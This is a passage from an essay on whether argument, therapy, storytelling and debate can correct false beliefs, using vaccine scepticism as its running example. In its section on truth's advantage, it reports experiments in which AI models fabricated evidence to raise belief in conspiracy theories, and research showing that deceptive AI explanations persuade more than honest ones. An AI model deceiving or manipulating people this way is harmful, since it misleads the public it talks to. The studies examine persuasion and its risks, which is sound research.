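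These corrections also seem to have faded faster than those in 2024. Among believers who argued with the AI, the average rating fell from 82.3 to 67.4 immediately afterwards, then rose to 70.3 a month later, so four-fifths of the drop remained. But the control group's ratings had also fallen by then, and Rabb and colleagues estimate that only about half of the original effect remained. That is still better than the result of most fact-checks, but it is a reason not to treat the lasting effect found in 2024 as typical.

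The method has also worked on a belief closely tied to party loyalty. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested it on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The AI reduced their confidence in the particular claim they had described, with the largest drop among the strongest believers. Tailoring the argument to people's values worked no better than tailoring it to their information.

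### Who seems to be speaking

Jane might listen to a machine because it has no obvious stake in the dispute, or dismiss it because a large company built it. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, although an AI wrote all the replies. Belief fell equally in the two groups, but 21% of those told they were talking to an expert suspected it was an AI.

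Boissin and colleagues also included people with unsupported beliefs that involve no conspiracy, such as pseudoscientific ones. These people's ratings fell by 5 points, compared with 10 for the conspiracy believers. If conspiracy beliefs were unusually resistant to evidence, the conspiracy believers' ratings should have fallen less.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) got a different result when they varied who participants thought they were talking to. They used conspiracy theories about COVID-19, which are closer to Jane's belief than theories about the Moon landings are. The argument lowered belief by 7.9 points more than an irrelevant conversation did when participants knew they were talking to an AI, and by 13.8 points more when they thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Belief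 ended below the midpoint for 12% of the first group and 18% of the second, compared with fewer than 1% of controls.

The human label may not explain the whole effect, because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and such people may be more suspicious in general and harder to persuade. The excluded participants were similar to the rest in initial beliefs, age and education, but they may still have differed in how suspicious they were.

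Neither experiment supports the idea that the method works only because people defer to machines. That is encouraging for doctors, who could use the same arguments themselves. But no human wrote the arguments in either study, and few doctors could reply instantly to every unusual claim a patient might make.

The speaker's reputation can still matter. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that ChatGPT was less successful at correcting misconceptions about economics when people thought it was politically biased. A government chatbot that defended vaccines might have the same problem with the people it was meant to reach.

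### From paid surveys to ordinary life

Most of the participants in these studies were Americans who take online surveys for money. Participants in *Just the Facts* did not know beforehand that the subject would be conspiracy theories, and few dropped out when they learned. This makes it less likely that only open-minded believers took part, but it does not show how many believers would choose such a conversation without being paid. The researchers have also not tested the method on active members of conspiracy groups, who would have to answer to fellow members afterwards.

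The chatbot from the 2024 study was released on a public website, DebunkBot, which had more than 30,000 visitors in its first few months. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, found that most left without finishing a conversation and that about a third of those who finished withheld their data. Among those he could analyse, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. The most common response was 100% certainty both before and after the conversation.

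Without a control group, these percentages cannot show how much the conversation changed anyone's mind. The visitors also may not have been believers, and if they were, they were unusual ones. More of them had a doctorate than had only finished high school, and 68% leaned Democratic.

As with fact-checks, the effect on the public depends on how many people the argument reaches. If only one believer in twenty agrees to a conversation that lowers belief by 13 points, average belief among believers falls by less than a point. Repeated conversations might lower belief further, but only if people were willing to come back.

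There is even less evidence about what people do afterwards. In the 2024 study, participants who had discussed their theory said they were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted it, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. They were not significantly less willing to join a protest in support of it, though few had wanted to before. Conversations held after Kirk's assassination had no effect on support for political violence, which was already low.

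These are statements about attitudes and intentions, and the researchers did not observe whether anyone acted on them. In KFF's poll, parents' beliefs about vaccines were only loosely related to their vaccination decisions. If a conversation moved Jane from 80 to 66, that would be a real correction, but her son might still miss his MMR vaccine.

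## What reaches people whom evidence does not

After a conversation in which they heard good arguments tailored to them, most committed conspiracy believers still thought their theory was more likely true than false. Therapists who treat delusions, campaigners who try to reduce prejudice and relatives of sect members often deal with people who are even harder to persuade, and many bring up evidence only late in the conversation or never.

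### Delusions and other firm beliefs

Jane Novax's belief resists evidence much as a delusion does, but it brings her friends, whereas a delusion usually isolates the person who has it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think this kind of harm is what makes a delusion an illness. Others point to a fault in the process that produced it, such as a distorted perception. The first account has trouble with cases where losing a delusion does harm. For example, a man who stops believing that he is a famous broadcaster may become suicidal when he realises how long he has been unwell. The second has trouble because the reasoning biases that psychologists find in deluded patients are also common in everyone else.

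So there is probably no sharp boundary between delusions and other fixed beliefs, and the treatment of delusions may hold lessons for the others. Unlike Jane, though, people with persecutory delusions (the belief that others mean to harm them) are frightened, and this difference matters for therapy.

### Testing a delusion

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for psychosis is the treatment closest to arguing with a delusion. Suppose a man believes that his neighbours plan to attack him. A therapist asks how he reached this conclusion, helps him think of other explanations for the noises he hears through the wall, and works out ways for him to test the belief. The results are modest. *A life more ordinary*, a study of patients' experiences of a newer therapy, cites meta-analyses that found effect sizes of 0.3 to 0.4 for persecutory delusions.

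That newer therapy is the Feeling Safe Programme. *Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme)* (Freeman, Emsley and colleagues, 2021) describes a persecutory delusion as a belief about danger that is kept alive by worry, poor sleep, low self-confidence and constant precautions. Patients choose which of these to work on. Therapists also encourage every patient to go into situations they fear without their usual precautions.

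The man's precautions keep his belief from being tested. If he goes out only after checking that the street is empty, he expects to get home safely whether or not his neighbours are dangerous, so a safe trip gives him no evidence either way. If he stops checking, and thinks dangerous neighbours would have a one-in-five chance of attacking him on any walk, each safe walk has a likelihood ratio of 0.8. If he began 87% sure that they were dangerous and treats each walk as a separate test, ten safe walks should lower his confidence to about 42%.

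Freeman and colleagues randomly assigned 130 patients to Feeling Safe or to befriending, in which the same therapists chatted with them about everyday subjects. Both treatments lasted six months, and nearly all the patients were also prescribed antipsychotic drugs.

| | Feeling Safe | Befriending |
|---|---|---|
| Average certainty before treatment | 87% | 86% |
| Average certainty after six months | 49% | 60% |
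| Average certainty after twelve months | 50% | 59% |
| Patients less than 50% sure after six months | 51% | 35% |

After adjustments, Feeling Safe lowered patients' certainty by 10.7 points more than befriending did at six months, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 19.8. At twelve months the advantage was 8.4 points and was no longer statistically significant, and the difference in how many patients fell below 50% certainty was not significant either.

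Freeman and colleagues give the six-month effect size as 0.86 and believe their results are the largest yet for persistent delusions. But they divided the difference between the groups by the spread of scores before treatment, which was only about 12 points because they had admitted only people who were at least 60% sure of their delusion. Dividing by the spread at six months, about 32 points, gives roughly 0.34. That is still a good result against another active treatment. The researchers found only two earlier trials that had compared ordinary CBT for psychosis with befriending, and CBT did no better than befriending by the end of treatment in either trial.

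### How much of the therapy is argument

Very little of the Feeling Safe programme resembles a debate. Only one of the 64 patients completed the module it offered on improving reasoning, while 56 completed the one on entering feared situations. The patients collected evidence themselves on the street rather than taking a therapist's word for it.

The befriended patients' certainty also fell by about 27 points, although their therapists did not argue with them. The trial selected people with high scores, so some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, and we can't tell how much because every group had a therapist. But company may cause some of the improvement that therapists credit to their techniques.

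Jenner, Payne and colleagues reanalysed the same trial in *Learning How to Improve the Treatment of Persecutory Delusions* (2025). About a quarter of the Feeling Safe patients had hardly improved, and all of them had started out very certain of their delusions. Similar patients seemed to do better with befriending, but the comparison involved fewer than 30 people, and the researchers had to estimate which befriended patients belonged in it. The researchers suggest testing whether some patients need a period of befriending before they can use the therapy.

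In *Efficacy of an emotion-oriented cognitive behavior therapy for delusions (CBTd-E)*, Mehl, Hautmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether therapy could reduce delusions by working on emotions and self-image while leaving the belief alone. Of the 94 German patients, half received the therapy and half stayed on a waiting list. Treated patients worried less, slept better and thought better of themselves, but their delusions did not improve significantly. The estimated effect on delusions was 0.45 in favour of the therapy, with a range so wide that the true effect could be large or slightly harmful. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that patients also need to test the belief.

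Another approach teaches patients about common reasoning errors. The review *Metacognitive training for psychosis (MCT)* reports that three of five meta-analyses found an effect on delusions, but grades all of that evidence as weak.

### Stories on the doorstep

Campaigners against prejudice use a method called deep canvassing. A canvasser knocks on a stranger's door, asks what he thinks about an issue such as immigration, and listens without criticising. She tells him about an immigrant she knows, and asks about a time when someone showed him compassion when he needed it. Then she addresses common misconceptions and explains her own view.

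The first famous study of the method, published in *Science* in 2014 by Michael LaCour and Donald Green, reported that canvassers had changed Californians' minds about same-sex marriage. When David Broockman and Joshua Kalla started a similar study, they could persuade only 2.7% of voters to take part, compared with LaCour and Green's 12%. They called the survey company to ask how it had managed this and learned that it had not been involved, as Akpan (2016) recounts in *Brief, face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says*. Green said that LaCour had faked the research, which LaCour denied, and *Science* retracted the article.

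Broockman and Kalla then ran a trial with 501 voters in South Florida (*Durably reducing transphobia*, 2016). A single conversation of about ten minutes made voters warmer towards transgender people for at least three months. But canvassers had used stories and arguments together, so nobody could tell which had mattered.

Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, separated the effect of stories from that of the rest of the conversation. Before the 2018 US elections, canvassers in Tennessee and California spoke to 2,374 voters. Some voters had the full conversation about unauthorised immigrants, some had the same conversation without the stories, and the rest had a brief chat about something else. Two further experiments concerned transgender people.

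| Conversation | Effect on everyone who answered | Effect on those who began the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants: arguments and personal stories | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Immigrants: arguments only | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.03 |
| Transgender people: arguments, personal stories and a video | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Transgender people: arguments and a video story | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Transgender people: arguments and personal stories, by phone | 0.04 | 0.08 |

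These effects are small. With an effect of 0.08, about 53% of the people who had the full conversation would score above the control group's average, instead of 50%. On a typical immigration policy, strong support rose from 29% to 33%. But the effect was still present about four and a half months later, when most fact-checks would have lost much of their effect.

The full conversations averaged 11 minutes and those without stories averaged 5, so the extra attention may have helped. Kalla and Broockman reply that filling out the shorter conversations with something else would have introduced another difference.

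Later experiments suggest that the story matters more than the listening. In *Listen for a change?*, canvassers talked to 1,485 Americans by video about unauthorised immigration. A story about an immigrant changed attitudes for at least five weeks. When canvassers listened carefully, people liked them more but were no easier to persuade. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) found that hearing about the other group's experience was enough, so voters may not need to tell a story of their own.

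The effects do not always last. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025) reports that conversations about jails changed opinions for a week, but that much less of the change remained after an opposing message or after six months.

### What a story changes

Whether someone who came to America illegally as a child should have legal status is partly a question of values, so a voter who comes to agree with the canvasser has not necessarily corrected a belief. This may be why the results differ so much from those on conspiracy theories, where an AI that used stories and feelings instead of facts achieved little. A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, and sympathy for the victims of 9/11 has no bearing on who planned the attacks.

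A story can be evidence, but it is usually weak. Meeting one honest immigrant refutes the claim that all immigrants are criminals, but you can't infer much from it about immigrants in general. An opponent could tell an equally true story about an immigrant who killed someone. Scott Alexander calls stories symmetric weapons because they work as well for the side that is wrong as for the side that is right.

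They can also change people's feelings without improving their understanding. Hertel-Fernandez and Porter (2021), in *Analogic Perspective-Taking and Attitudes Toward Political Organizations*, showed Americans videos of a teacher describing what her union had done. Viewers thought better of teachers' unions and became more willing to pay taxes for education. Some versions also made them more supportive of rules that unions have fought against, such as regular votes on whether a union may keep bargaining. In a follow-up survey, many people thought those rules would help unions.

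On immigration, argument does not always do worse than gentler methods. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* compared direct argument with motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for change, and generally found no significant difference between them among people who started with similar views. In *Deep Canvassing using AI reduces prejudice toward undocumented immigrants*, however, attitudes changed most when the AI told a concrete story to someone with no experience of immigration, while purely informational exchanges did not predict any change. The researchers did not randomly assign people to these types of conversation, so those who got the story may have been easier to persuade.

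### Leaving a sect

A 2019 article in New Humanist describes a man called Dylan, who grew up in a strict sect that expected the apocalypse and believed its teachings for 26 years. The writer had spent two years interviewing people who had changed their minds. Dylan discovered that his wife had never believed the teachings and had married him hoping he would one day change his mind. He trusted her more than the elders, and he left the sect.

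The writer says the decision was about whom Dylan believed and had almost nothing to do with what he believed. But his wife's disbelief was also evidence. She had heard the same sermons, she had no outsider's prejudice against the sect, and he had years of experience of her judgement. He had presumably also counted her among the believers, and if she could hide her doubts, others could too, so the agreement around him was a weaker reason to believe than it had seemed. His love for her may have mattered more than this evidence, but we can't tell from his story.

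It is also only one story, from someone who left. Megan Phelps-Roper and Derek Black, whose friendships with opponents helped them out of extreme movements, also left. Such cases cannot show how many people learn that a husband or wife has stopped believing and stay in the group, or give up the marriage instead. More interviews with former members would have the same gap, so researchers would have to follow people who stay as well, and preferably offer some of them help at random. The evidence that personal relationships help people leave is therefore much weaker than the evidence on therapy or canvassing.

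McCormick (2023), in *Engaging with “Fringe” Beliefs*, quotes a former neo-Nazi who tries to change racists' minds and says that facts never do it. She also cites evidence that this claim is too sweeping. Some followers of QAnon, a movement based on the belief that Satan-worshipping paedophiles secretly control the government, gave up their beliefs when its predictions failed, and others became less sure.

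### Listening with a closed mind

Jane's brother might stop arguing and ask her, sympathetically, how she came to distrust vaccines. He has no intention of changing his own mind. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl calls this closed-minded engagement and thinks it puts the listener in an awkward position.

According to McCormick, Fantl argues that if the brother knows that vaccines do not cause autism, he also knows that any argument that they do must be misleading, even one he cannot answer. So he should not let such an argument lower his confidence. But if he asks for Jane's reasons as though they might persuade him, he deceives her about the kind of conversation they are having. If he admits that his mind is closed, she will probably become defensive, and he will fail to persuade her.

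The first step is risky because Jane also thinks she knows things and could dismiss every study in the same way. The argument protects only people who really have knowledge, and people cannot always tell whether they do.

Fantl's example comes from the Listening Project, an organisation that tries to resolve community conflicts. One of its members, Walters, asked a man with racist views a series of friendly questions. Fantl finds this insincere because Walters hid his disagreement and part of his purpose. McCormick replies that keeping something back is not the same as deceiving. People seldom tell an angry friend straight away that his anger is unreasonable, and nobody calls that a lie. She admits that the cases differ, because asking someone for reasons normally suggests a shared inquiry in which either person could turn out to be wrong.

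Fantl may be too pessimistic about honesty. When Costello and colleagues warned conspiracy believers that the AI would try to change their minds, the believers' views shifted nearly as much as without the warning. That result may not carry over from a chatbot to a brother, and "nothing you say could change my mind" is harder to hear than "I hope to change your mind". Still, he could truthfully say that he doubts she will persuade him but wants to understand how she got there, and many people would accept that.

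The other worry is that this approach is disrespectful. The philosopher Peter Strawson distinguished the participant attitude, in which people treat each other as responsible adults and feel gratitude or resentment, from the objective attitude, in which one person regards another as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Jane's brother seems to take the objective attitude if he works out which of her needs the belief serves and then tries to meet them some other way.

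McCormick accepts that he is, in part, but argues that the two attitudes can mix. She borrows an example from the philosopher Mark Schroeder, whose wife snaps at him about the jasmine she had praised a week earlier. He blames her bad afternoon at work. McCormick thinks insisting on a reasoned discussion of the jasmine would be less respectful, because it would ignore his wife's state.

That is convincing about a bad mood, but Jane has held her belief for years and defends it with arguments, so she could fairly object to someone treating it as a symptom. Patients in the Feeling Safe trial had agreed to treatment and chose what to work on, so they were partners in managing their own minds, whereas Jane has not agreed to anything. Her brother would do better to pursue McCormick's own aim, which is to help the believer notice what is keeping the belief in place. If he says, "I think you would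 find this easier to doubt if your friends doubted it", he gives her a claim about herself that she can consider and reject.

### Alternatives to reason, or ways to get it heard

Feeling Safe mostly helps people take in evidence. A patient who sleeps better and worries less can more easily walk down the street and notice that nothing bad happens. Befriending is harder to describe this way, because if company alone made patients less sure of their delusions, it corrected their beliefs without giving them a reason to change them.

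The stories used in deep canvassing may have made voters willing to listen to the arguments, or may have persuaded them without the arguments. Kalla and Broockman's 2019 tests can't distinguish between these because every version included arguments. The union videos suggest that a story can persuade people without arguments, but their viewers ended up supporting policies they misunderstood.

A single message can also offer reasons and appeal to feelings. *An authoritarianism-compatible text changes British attitudes towards EU immigration* describes a survey of 3,067 people in which a text changed attitudes by combining shared values, evidence from trusted sources and an emotional appeal. Readers could still check the evidence, whatever made them willing to read it.

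Suppose Jane's closest friend in her group admits that she had her son vaccinated. Jane learns that someone who shares her suspicion of drug companies still judged the vaccine safe enough for her child, and that at least one friend would not end their friendship if Jane did the same. Only the first is a reason to think the vaccine is safe, but Jane may need the second before she can give that reason any weight.

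## Whether argument favours truth over falsehood

Most of the experiments described so far gave people either good arguments for true claims or no arguments. They show that many people respond to argument. But argument will correct a public's beliefs only if it persuades people of true claims more than of false ones, which is called a truth advantage.

Suppose every conversation about vaccines moves the listener 12 points in the direction the speaker wants, whether or not the speaker is right. If six conversations in ten defend vaccines, listeners move towards the truth by an average of 2.4 points per conversation. If only four in ten do, listeners move away from it by the same amount. Listeners are equally open to argument in both cases, but on average they move towards whichever side has more of the conversations.

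### Arguing for conspiracy theories

In 2026 Costello and colleagues published four experiments in which an AI argued for or against a conspiracy theory. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. They then assigned the AI's side at random. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

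One participant suspected that the government was using aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. The AI supplied invented evidence for this, and the participant's confidence rose from 49 to 99.

The first two experiments used different versions of GPT-4o and allowed them to make up evidence. The third required the model to use accurate claims.

| Experiment | What the AI could say | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims (for / against) |
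|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1,092 people) | Anything | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Second (814 people) | Anything | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| Third (818 people) | Accurate claims only | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% / 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, arguments for and against the theory had about equal effects on average. Participants in the first experiment rated the arguments for the theory as slightly stronger than those against it (4.11 vs. 3.84 out of 5) and said they had learned more from them. These results are evidence against the assumption that people can generally tell better arguments from worse ones. Novelty may partly explain them, since most people have already heard the official account of the Moon landings, and the case against it contains more that is new to them.

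The averages don't show one difference that favours truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Part of this gap may come from the scale. The average starting point was 55, and if the ratings followed a bell curve, about nine in ten people had room to fall by 40 points but only two in three had room to rise that far. That would explain some of the gap, but not most of it.

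### What gave truth an advantage

Requiring accurate claims cut the effect of arguing for a theory by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, but hardly changed the effect of arguing against one, which was 11 points. With effects of that size, arguments against a false theory could offset arguments for it even if they made up only three in ten conversations.

The rule worked partly by changing which side the AI took. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and it often argued against the theory once it began setting out accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the AI still had about 64% of the effect the same model had when it could invent evidence.

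A speaker who says only true things can mislead people by choosing which ones to say, as the CDC's autism page did with the Danish study. Even in the first two experiments, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory raised belief in it by about 11 points. A fact-checker who tested each statement separately would pass most of what the AI said in those conversations.

The rule also applied to the speaker and did not change how listeners judged arguments. The fourth experiment used four leading models of the time and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 generally promoted the theories when asked, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory, which lowered belief by 14 points, but a campaigner who wants to deceive people will not choose a model that does this.

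Correcting the false arguments afterwards also worked. The researchers told people that the AI might have misled them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. So a belief people have just acquired from a bad argument is not especially hard to remove. But the correction came within minutes and reached everyone, whereas few readers of a false article see the fact-check. The true argument also came second, and the researchers did not test what happens when a false argument answers a true one.

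In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues also asked people to draft a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. After arguments against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22. When Claude, Gemini or Grok was asked to promote the theory, the proportion who would share a supporting post rose by less than 9 points with each model, and none of these increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, which was given the same task but usually argued against the theory, that proportion fell by 21 points. People may be reluctant to say in public what they only half believe, for fear of looking foolish. If they behave the same way with real posts, false arguments will spread less than their effect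 on private belief suggests.

### Persuasive claims and accurate ones

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied, on a much larger scale, how persuasiveness relates to accuracy. The researchers had 19 AI models talk with 76,977 UK adults and argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims.

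The AI was most persuasive when it made many factual claims. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to use moral appeals or deep canvassing did worse than either. On average, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

The methods that made the AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions.

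That does not mean people prefer falsehoods, because among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to fabricate information, and it persuaded people no better than before. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the proportion of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But together the results suggest that a model that has to keep producing facts runs short of accurate ones and adds inaccurate ones, and that listeners respond to the number of claims.

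This is still a problem for the idea that truth has an advantage, because it means false claims persuade people about as well as true ones. A dishonest speaker can also keep making claims after an honest one has run out of facts. However, the study cannot show whether people ended up nearer the truth, because many of the issues were policy questions with no agreed right answer.

Listeners may be better at noticing bad logic than false facts, because they can judge for themselves whether a conclusion follows from the reasons given but usually have to look elsewhere to find out whether those reasons are true. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 Americans to rate headlines or trivia before and after an AI told them whether each was true. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more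 than honest ones did, but less so when the explanation did not support its conclusion. The materials were not entirely reliable, since the researchers classed as true a statement that an aircraft's black box is black, and classed as deceptive an explanation that correctly described it as orange.

### One speaker or two

In these experiments a single speaker made a case and nobody answered, so they tested only the effect of hearing one side. Milton imagined Truth and Falsehood wrestling, and Scott Alexander's claim on Slate Star Codex that argument is an asymmetric weapon concerned people who disagree and talk to each other. Testing their view requires experiments in which opposing speakers can answer each other.

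Even a single speaker can have an advantage in telling the truth if listeners know something about the subject. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid people for correct quiz answers and paid others to talk them into right or wrong answers. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Human persuaders raised this by 7.8 points when they argued for right answers and lowered it by 7.8 points when they argued for wrong ones. The AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised it by 12.2 points and lowered it by 15.1.

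These figures seem to show no truth advantage, or even a disadvantage, because most answers were right to begin with, which left more right answers to change than wrong ones to correct. In net terms, the human persuaders corrected about 26% of the wrong answers and changed about 11% of the right ones to wrong ones. For Claude, the figures were 41% and 22%. By this measure, truth was roughly twice as persuasive as falsehood, probably because people who know an answer are hard to talk out of it.

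The quiz takers also learned from experience. After Claude had argued for a wrong answer and failed to weaken someone's confidence in the right one, that person followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. People who have only a single conversation about a conspiracy theory don't get this chance to learn whether the other party is reliable.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, directly compared one speaker with two. They asked 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views about COVID-19, to judge claims such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. In some sessions, a single AI adviser argued for the right answer half the time. In the others, two AIs argued for opposite answers. Participants could question the AIs in both kinds of session.

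With one adviser, accuracy barely changed, from 61.4% to 60.0%. But true answers were again more persuasive than false ones. When the adviser disagreed with someone, it persuaded them 75% of the time if they were wrong and 51% of the time if they were right.

The explanation is the same as in the quiz. If 60 of 100 people start out right and each person gets an adviser who disagrees with them, about 30 of the 60 will switch to the wrong answer, and about 30 of the 40 who started out wrong will switch to the right one. That leaves 60 people right, as before. At these rates, repeating the exercise would never raise accuracy much above 60%. A truth advantage can therefore exist without improving a public's beliefs, if people hear each side alone and hear the false side as often as the true one.

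With two AI advisers, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, and sceptics gained as much as everyone else. People with mainstream views benefited mainly because they switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often, in 8.6% of sessions with two advisers compared with 22.9% of sessions with one.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern on unfamiliar scientific topics. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate between two AIs, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who talked with a single AI. However, each group had fewer than a hundred people, and the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of its improvement would probably have happened if people had just guessed again, and 57.6% is not far above chance.

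So the evidence that truth has an advantage is modest when people hear both sides, and much weaker when they hear only one. But the contests were unusually fair, because both AIs were equally skilled and had equal time, and every listener heard both. Jane Novax mostly hears about vaccines from people who agree with her, so her position is closer to that of someone with one adviser.

### When the right side cannot explain itself

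Alexander later worried that even a fair contest could favour the wrong side. His argument in Slate Star Codex's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* draws on *The Secret of Our Success*, anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book about how customs evolve. A well-known example is manioc, a root that contains cyanide. According to *Reason isn't magic* (Benquo, 2019), indigenous South Americans prepared it in slow, elaborate steps that removed the poison, though the steps had no obvious purpose. The Portuguese took the plant to Africa without these steps, and people who ate a lot of it over many years fell ill.

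According to this argument, useful customs spread because the groups that have them do better, even if nobody knows why the customs are useful. People defending a sound custom may therefore have no good reason to offer for it. The side that can give reasons has an advantage in debate, so critics of such a custom will tend to win even though they are wrong.

Alexander sees this in his work as a psychiatrist. Many autistic people make repetitive movements, such as flapping their hands, and cannot explain why. It is easy to get them to agree that the movements do nothing but distract others, but stopping makes their lives worse. He also thinks that in Britain around 1900 the best-informed people mostly favoured socialism and many of its opponents could cite only God, king or tradition, yet he believes the opponents were right.

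He also describes "epistemic traps", questions on which the easy arguments support one answer and the difficult ones support another. Someone who thinks a little harder about such a question may move further from the truth. The vaccine dispute is an example. Parents often first notice signs of autism at around the age when children have their MMR vaccine. The timing obviously looks suspicious, but seeing why it proves little requires comparing autism rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated children.

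One reply is that customs like preparing manioc may have had reasons behind them all along. In a comment on Benquo's post, the reader DirectedEvolution pointed out that badly prepared manioc can make people sick within hours, and argued that the methods came from observation and deliberate experiment. This is a plausible account of how people learned to prevent sudden poisoning, but it is less convincing for the harder case of small amounts of cyanide that do harm over years.

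A better reply is that a custom's survival is itself evidence that its defenders can cite. "People here have prepared it this way for centuries and stayed healthy" is a reason that a critic can assess, even if nobody can explain the chemistry. In a comment republished on Slate Star Codex, a reader similarly argues that rational people have to use tradition as a source of facts because they cannot work everything out for themselves. Survival is limited evidence, since customs can spread without being good for people. Alexander accepts that survival does not show that a custom is ethical. He also notes that demanding reasons for traditions is itself a tradition, about five hundred years old, with a good record.

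His example of socialism also shows debate working slowly rather than failing. By his own account, the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek made the first good arguments against central planning a quarter of a century later. People who relied on God, king and tradition also opposed votes for women, so being unable to explain a custom is not evidence that it is sound.

This argument doesn't help Jane, whose belief about MMR is only a few decades old and has no record of keeping children healthy. It is more useful to a mother who vaccinates her children because everyone she knows does. She might well lose a debate with Jane, but she could reasonably answer that children have been given the vaccine for about fifty years, and that measles became rare wherever nearly all of them had it.

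## Models of how a debating public reaches the truth or misses it

A mother who vaccinates her children because everyone she knows does so is relying on other people's judgement. The agreement of a hundred parents is strong evidence if each looked into the question separately, but it is worth no more than one parent's opinion if ninety-nine of them copied the first. Experiments on single conversations cannot show how such copying affects a whole public, so mathematicians, economists and philosophers build models of imaginary publics, in which they decide what the truth is and change one assumption at a time. These models show what could happen and why, but not how often it happens in real life.

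### Why a majority can be wiser than its members

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published what is now called the jury theorem. It describes a group voting between two answers, one of them correct. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters judge independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its accuracy rises with the size of the group.

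| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

If each voter is right with probability *p*, the majority's accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows when *p* > ½, and approaches 0 when *p* < ½, because luck matters less in a larger group. With 101 voters, each right 55% of the time, the expected number of correct votes is about 5 more than half, and luck typically moves the total by about 5 either way. With a hundred times as many voters, the expected lead is a hundred times as large, but the effect of luck is only ten times as large.

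Condorcet used the theorem to argue that more people should take part in decisions, according to *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020). But when most people are misinformed, the theorem is an equally good argument against wider participation, as the right-hand column shows. Small changes in individual accuracy near 50% have large effects on the majority's accuracy. If each of 1,001 voters goes from being right 49% of the time to 51%, the majority's accuracy rises from about 26% to 74%. A school lesson that made each pupil slightly better at judging health claims, or an advertising campaign that made each slightly worse, could therefore matter a great deal.

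*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) cites proofs that majority votes become reliable in large groups even when voters differ in accuracy, provided their average accuracy is above one half, though adding much weaker voters can make a small group less accurate at first. It describes independence between voters as perhaps the hardest assumption to relax, and arguably the most important in practice.

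Independence means that, whichever answer is correct, one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. Suppose the 101 voters all take their opinions from five commentators, each followed by about a fifth of the voters and each independently right 55% of the time. The majority of voters is right only when at least three commentators are, which happens 59% of the time, compared with 84% if the voters were independent. Adding a million more followers would not raise that chance. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* gives an extreme example in which all the voters choose alike, so the better candidate's chance of winning is the same however many people vote.

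Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that what makes people more competent also tends to make them less independent. People become better informed by reading the same good sources and talking to one another, which also leads them to make the same mistakes. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that larger groups tend to be more reliable, but that the claim that huge groups are nearly infallible rests on unjustified assumptions.

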